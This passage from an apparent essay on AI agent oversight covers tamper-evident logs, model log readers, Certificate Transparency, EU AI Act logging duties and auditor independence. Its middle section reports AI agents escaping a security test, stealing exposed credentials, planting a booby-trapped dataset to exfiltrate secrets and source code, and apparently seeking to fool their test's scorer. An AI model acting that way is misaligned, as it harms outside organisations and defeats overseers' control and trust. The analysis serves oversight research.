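Readers were also poor at noticing alterations. Gemini found most of them, but it also labeled 42% of the genuine records as altered. Claude was the best of the three at telling altered records from genuine ones, but if one record in a hundred were altered, a company using it would still get about ten false alarms for each alteration it found.

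Missing text was the hardest to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply from the model and 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted more of the faithful records (11 of 14) than of those lacking a reply (8 of 14). Both models did better with an invented sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases. But when asked only what had happened, Claude repeated the invented sentence in all 14 cases as though the agent had written it.

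Dai and colleagues refined the alterations in the main test until a strong model, shown both versions, couldn't tell which one was altered, so they were harder to spot than a careless forger's would be. Stronger models than these three are now available and may notice more, but no reader can detect a missing reply if the rest of the record shows no trace of it.

Software should check for changes by comparing two independent records, which is more reliable than having any of these readers look for a change in one. The readers should explain what went wrong, which a comparison of hashes can't do. A company that uses model readers should also label the passages that come from an independent source, because the models can't reliably identify them.

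### Reading 17,613 actions at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what reading outputs involves in an emergency. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test that ran without some of the usual safeguards. They got into Hugging Face's systems with the help of passwords and access keys that people had exposed on the internet.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, contains 17,613 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related steps. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on the busiest day, Saturday 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each action, reading that day's actions would take 256 hours, and reading the whole log would take 587 hours. Reading one action from each cluster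 would still take about 209 hours.

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face ran model agents over the whole log to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. A model had also raised the first alarm by sorting through routine security data and connecting several signals.

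Even specialists found the material hard to interpret. According to SANS, which trains security professionals, each of the agents' early probes was too weak to trigger an alert. The log was also full of the agents' musings and of test code that resembled malicious software. A reader that judges one action at a time, as many filters do, could pass every probe, so a person or program has to read them together.

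Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again. A business that relies on a model to read its logs after an incident should probably test in advance whether the model will process them.

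#### How fast a reader would have had to be

Readers can use the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident to work out what quicker review could have prevented. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers processed the file and returned its own secret settings. By 05:04, the agents had shared the stolen credentials with each other.

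That sequence took 29 minutes, so a reader who checked every half hour would have been too late to stop it. But the agents didn't download Hugging Face's private source code until 0:50 on 13 July, almost 44 hours later. Review within half an hour could have prevented that theft and most of the others. Preventing the first theft would have required a check before the server processed the file.

Quick review also works only if the reader draws the right conclusion. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using an internal software server as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and it continued.

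The company shut the server down on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage, but resumed the tests two days later. It did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of models that read its agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule is a sensible response to what happened in June because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one that staff can't rule out in time halts an experiment.

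OpenAI says that its new monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The monitoring also takes compute. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

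#### What a thorough reading cost

Careful review after the event was also expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three people working at OpenAI's offices for six days with about $400,000 in free model credits, some of which they used for experiments. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* says they analysed more than 1,300 transcripts. Three people couldn't have read that much closely in six days, so models presumably did most of the reading.

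Because the records survived, the investigators could do this work weeks after the attack, and software could group the actions first so that less needed human attention. But the records didn't settle why the agents acted as they did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI likewise describes them as looking for solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had only the traces on its side of the attack, but OpenAI had all the transcripts that the METR team read and still reached a different view. Which view is right affects what OpenAI should change in its training, and a more complete log of the same actions might not resolve the disagreement.

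## Who keeps the records and who must act on them

Almost two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff read a record of the agents' suspicious network activity, but nobody stopped the test. Premise 5 asserts that a record amounts to oversight, but this also depends on institutions. The people who can see the record need a reason to check it and the authority to act on what they find.

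The best precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes attempts to impersonate websites. It is close to what advocates of non-judging oversight layers want for AI, because the log operators don't have to judge whether a website is honest.

### How browsers enforce public logging

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to the bank's domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If one of them gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's domain, by mistake or on purpose, the criminal can pose as the bank, and the bank may never learn that the certificate exists.

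Certificate Transparency exposes such certificates in five steps.

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of each new certificate to several public logs, which use Merkle trees.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate.
3. The authority embeds these promises in the final certificate.
4. The browser looks for the promises and rejects a certificate without them.
5. The bank, or a service it hires, searches the logs for the bank's domain name and compares the results with the certificates the bank ordered.

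Google's guide *Certificate Transparency* describes how browser makers also examine an authority's certificates to see whether it follows its stated practices. Website owners rarely have to do anything to take part, because nearly every authority embeds the promises automatically, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*.

Certificate logs matter because browsers require them. Ristić (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge After Apple's Update*, points out that nothing technically required certificate authorities to publish their certificates, but browsers could refuse unpublished ones. Encryption Consulting's vendor guide, *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*, reports that since June 2026 Chrome's policy has also directly required authorities to log certificates.

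Google, which makes the Chrome browser, used this power on Symantec, then a large certificate authority. In 2015 Symantec issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission, and Google found one in the public logs. According to Google, Chrome began rejecting new Symantec certificates on 1 June 2016 if they were not properly logged. Few customers would buy a certificate that a major browser rejects, so Symantec had a strong commercial reason to comply. Chrome later extended the rule to all authorities for certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

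The system has limits. A log can sign a promise to add a certificate and then fail to add it. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) explains that Chrome at the time checked the signature on each promise but not whether the log had kept it, and describes a way to check. An organisation can also issue certificates for its own internal sites without logging them, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government guide. A fraudster who registers a new domain can get a valid, logged certificate for it. The logs show who issued a certificate for which domain, but not whether the website will cheat its visitors.

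### Could the same arrangement work for an AI agent?

Certificate Transparency works because an unlogged certificate has little effect, a domain's owner can easily check the logs, and browser makers can penalise an authority that breaks the rules. The company with the email agent could meet the first condition for some actions, but would have more trouble meeting the other two.

A certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so the browser can refuse an unlogged one before it deceives anybody. An email does its damage when the recipient reads it, and mail programs display unlogged emails too. The company could add a similar check by having its mail gateway deliver an email only after the operator of an outside log has promised to record it. The log can add the entry afterwards, so this need not take long. But the company controls the gateway and can switch the rule off, whereas Symantec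 couldn't switch off a rule in other people's browsers. To put the rule outside the company's control, the recipients' mail providers would have to refuse its unlogged emails.

Some outputs never reach a checkpoint. If the agent shows an employee the wrong balance and the employee repeats it over the phone, a gateway can't block the error.

A bank can easily check for certificates it didn't order because it knows which ones it ordered, its domain name is public, and software can compare its orders with the logged certificates. The agent's email harmed the customer whose balance it sent to someone else. The company can't publish its emails for that customer to search, and publishing their hashes wouldn't help because the customer has no copy of the email to compare with them.

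The company could instead notify customers automatically whenever the agent opens their files. A customer who learned that the agent had opened file 5820 during another customer's task could ask why. This would involve someone with a stake in the file without anyone having to read the emails first. But most notices would concern legitimate work, so customers might soon ignore them, and a notice wouldn't show what the agent wrote.

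Penalties are also harder to arrange. A few browser makers can cut an authority off from most of its market without going to court. No single party has similar power over every company that uses an AI agent. A large client can cancel a contract, and a compliance officer can suspend the agent if the company has given them that power. Anyone outside these relationships has to rely on the law to impose a penalty.

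### Logging and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places different duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties below apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that emails account summaries is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the company also used it to help decide who gets a loan.

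| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | A system that people can oversee while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assigning overseers, monitoring the system, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

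The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act doesn't specify fields for other high-risk systems, so a log could omit an email's recipient. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, add that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs. A file that any administrator can edit could therefore satisfy it.

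According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, and overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly as well as override and stop the system. For biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the Article 12 log must identify them. The log can prove that two people confirmed the match, but not that either of them checked it carefully.

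Deployers have the most explicit duty to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove compliance. A company should be able to say who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they must intervene, and who hears about a problem next.

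A lender would breach Article 26 if nobody monitored its log, even if the log were complete and signed. If its staff carefully reviewed every decision but its system couldn't record events, the system would fail Article 12. The Act therefore supports the weak conclusion, that recording helps evaluation, but is incompatible with the strong one for the systems it covers.

#### Later dates and unfinished standards

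None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The main reasons it gives for the delay are that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

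A system already in use before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission may limit several duties for products, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, where other EU safety law gives at least equal protection.

Standards could settle what a log must contain. ISO/IEC 24970 concerns logging by AI systems, and the European project prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Zhao, standards bodies were still drafting their guidance on logging in September 2026.

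The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agents' identities, known as AIMS, was then at its first working-group version. Unlike Article 12, it requires tamper-evident audit records, but it creates no legal duty. It also lets each company choose its own policy and decide what counts as compliance. A company could follow the draft and keep a trustworthy log but have no rule against sending one customer's balance to another. Zhao notes a similar gap in a US draft standard on documentation, which covers models and datasets but leaves whole AI systems to future work.

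### Internal auditors, outside firms and regulators

An internal audit team can usually see more of a company's records than an outsider can, but the company's managers can overrule it. An outside firm has its own managers, but the company pays it and usually controls its access to records. A regulator can demand records and impose penalties, but it has many companies to supervise.

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that who controls the auditor is only one part of independence. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

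- Who controls the auditor? Reviewing one's own work scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line 1, an outside firm that the company pays 2, and an auditor that a third party appoints and pays 3.
- How much technology does the auditor share with the system under audit? Using the same model family and tools scores 0. Using no shared AI components, with separate access to the data, scores 3.
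- Who could have altered the evidence? The agent's own account scores 0, the provider's ordinary logs 1, signed logs with outside checkpoints 2, and records from attested hardware 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account. That grade makes sense if the auditor does little more than run the model, since a trick that fools the agent may fool the auditor too, but it is too harsh if experienced people also read the emails and interview staff.

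Adding more models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. If the mistakes of n reviewers have a correlation of r, the number of independent opinions they provide is

`n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)`

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the judgments of nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent opinions, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than two. The models in the study were judging generated text, not auditing a company, so the correlation in an audit could be quite different.

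#### What independence might be worth

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared types of auditor by calculating how often each would find and report a fault that an invoice-checking agent had missed. They considered four kinds of fault: hidden instructions that suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. The last column gives each auditor's result for the kind of fault it was worst at finding.

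| Auditor | Auditor's technology | Evidence | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family | Provider's ordinary logs | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm | Same model family | Signed logs with checkpoints | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Different models and fixed rules | Attested records | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | Different models and fixed rules | Attested records | 83.7% | 77.3% |
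| Regulator's appointee | Different models and fixed rules | Provider's ordinary logs | 46.5% | 0% |
| Regulator's appointee | Different models and fixed rules | Attested records | 93.0% | 85.9% |

These percentages are calculated from assumptions, not measured in real audits. The first row, for the internal team, assumes that 90% of a same-family model's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. The auditing model then catches about ten of every 100 hidden-instruction faults that the agent missed. The calculation also assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which leaves about six. The team finds none of the rewritten logs or secret coordination, because the ordinary logs would show no trace of them. The average over the four kinds of fault is 3%.

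The assumed reporting rate rises to 90% for an outside firm and 100% for a regulator's appointee. The table therefore can't be used to test whether regulators' auditors are more candid, because it assumes they are. The calculation also leaves out false accusations and anything human auditors find for themselves.

The zeros are more informative because they show that if an operator can rewrite the log without leaving a trace, an auditor with no other evidence can't find the change, whoever appointed the auditor. The comparison also suggests that an internal team with a different model and better records could do more than an outside firm with neither. How much more is uncertain, since the internal team's worst case falls from 51.6% to 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about the auditor's technology.

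Strong evidence can also cover less than an auditor thinks. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. The hash of such a reading is correct, but it covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record include whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out.

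Existing rules mostly address who controls the auditor. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence doesn't mention the auditor's technology or the quality of the evidence. Auditors might not examine their own tools closely either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's audit regulator, which found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

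#### Access and the power to compel it

An independent auditor still needs access, and Regulation 2026/1744 gives the EU's AI Office powers to obtain it. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its AI system or preserve data. They can also appoint outside auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose penalties for each day of delay, in addition to fines for breaking the Act.

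These powers are the most similar to browser makers' power over certificate authorities, but they work more slowly. A browser automatically rejects an unlogged certificate, whereas the AI Office has to investigate, present preliminary findings and issue a decision that a court can review. The slower process protects companies from mistaken penalties, which matters when the dispute is about what an email meant rather than whether a signature is present.

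The AI Office's remit is also limited, mainly to AI in very large online platforms and search engines and to systems whose developer makes the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. If the company built a high-risk agent on another firm's model, national authorities would normally supervise the agent.

#### The American commitments

In the United States, the leading AI developers have promised to hire auditors, but no law requires them to. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced a timetable it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and will announce a process for introducing internal controls. These include controls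 to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

The dates add detail to a voluntary accord from September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the board committee will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is useful because it gives a named group the job of acting on the evidence.

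The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with auditors. If the developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors would score 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls them. Their scores for technology and evidence will depend on what the contracts allow the auditors to use and see.

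These audits will examine controls at companies that develop AI or supply its hardware. They won't show whether a customer's email agent sent the right balance, so the company that runs the agent still needs its own reviewer.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Investigators benefit when companies keep logs for a long time. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Office can generally impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but the Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. If a company deletes its logs after six months, they will be missing for the last four and a half years of that period. An order to preserve data helps only if the company receives it before deleting the logs.

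The same logs contain customers' account details, employees' requests and sometimes medical or legal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. It also lets people ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that the AI Act generally leaves these rights in place.

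The two laws partly defer to each other. Article 19, in the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires logs to be kept for six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse deletion when another law requires it to keep the data. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, treats the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A company with a high-risk system can therefore probably keep the required logs for six months, but it needs a separate justification for keeping them longer. The company with the email agent, whose system is probably not high-risk, needs its own justification from the first day.

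#### When one person's data is another's evidence

Suppose the agent emails customer A's balance to customer B. Customer B later closes their account and asks the company to delete all correspondence. If the company agrees, it may delete the only proof of what happened to customer A's data. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data it needs for legal claims, but customer A doesn't yet know there is anything to claim, and the company may not know either.

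Requests for copies can cause a similar problem. If customer B asks for every email the agent sent, a complete reply would disclose customer A's balance again. Somebody has to read the email to notice the balance and remove it, so even answering a privacy request can require judgement about what the text means.

Giving more people access to the logs also increases the number who could misuse them. An auditor who checks only hashes and permissions doesn't need to see the emails. The company can let a smaller group open the emails for a stated reason, and record each time they do. This reduces exposure but makes it harder for a reviewer to browse the emails and notice a fault nobody suspected.

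#### Deleting the text and keeping its hash

Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so a common way to allow deletion is to keep only hashes in the chain and store the encrypted text elsewhere. The company can then delete an email's text, and the remaining entries still pass every check. With selective disclosure, it can also show an auditor one email without revealing the rest.

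Destroying an encryption key can be quicker than finding every copy of the text, but this depends on how the system creates its keys. In the Agent Flight Recorder, deleting a single event's key achieves little, because the company can recalculate it from keys that events share. The company would have to either delete every copy of the event's encrypted text, or re-encrypt the other events under new keys and then destroy the shared ones.

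Some personal information can survive even then. The log may still show that the agent emailed a certain customer at 10:04 after opening a certain file. An outsider may also be able to guess a short text from its hash, unless the company salted the hash and destroyed the salt with the text. Salting doesn't remove the names, times and file numbers that an auditor uses to check structural rules. The company also can't recall a hash it has published on a blockchain or sent to outside witnesses.

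If customer A complains a month after the text is gone, the remaining log may prove that the agent opened both customers' files and then emailed customer B, but not whose balance the email contained.
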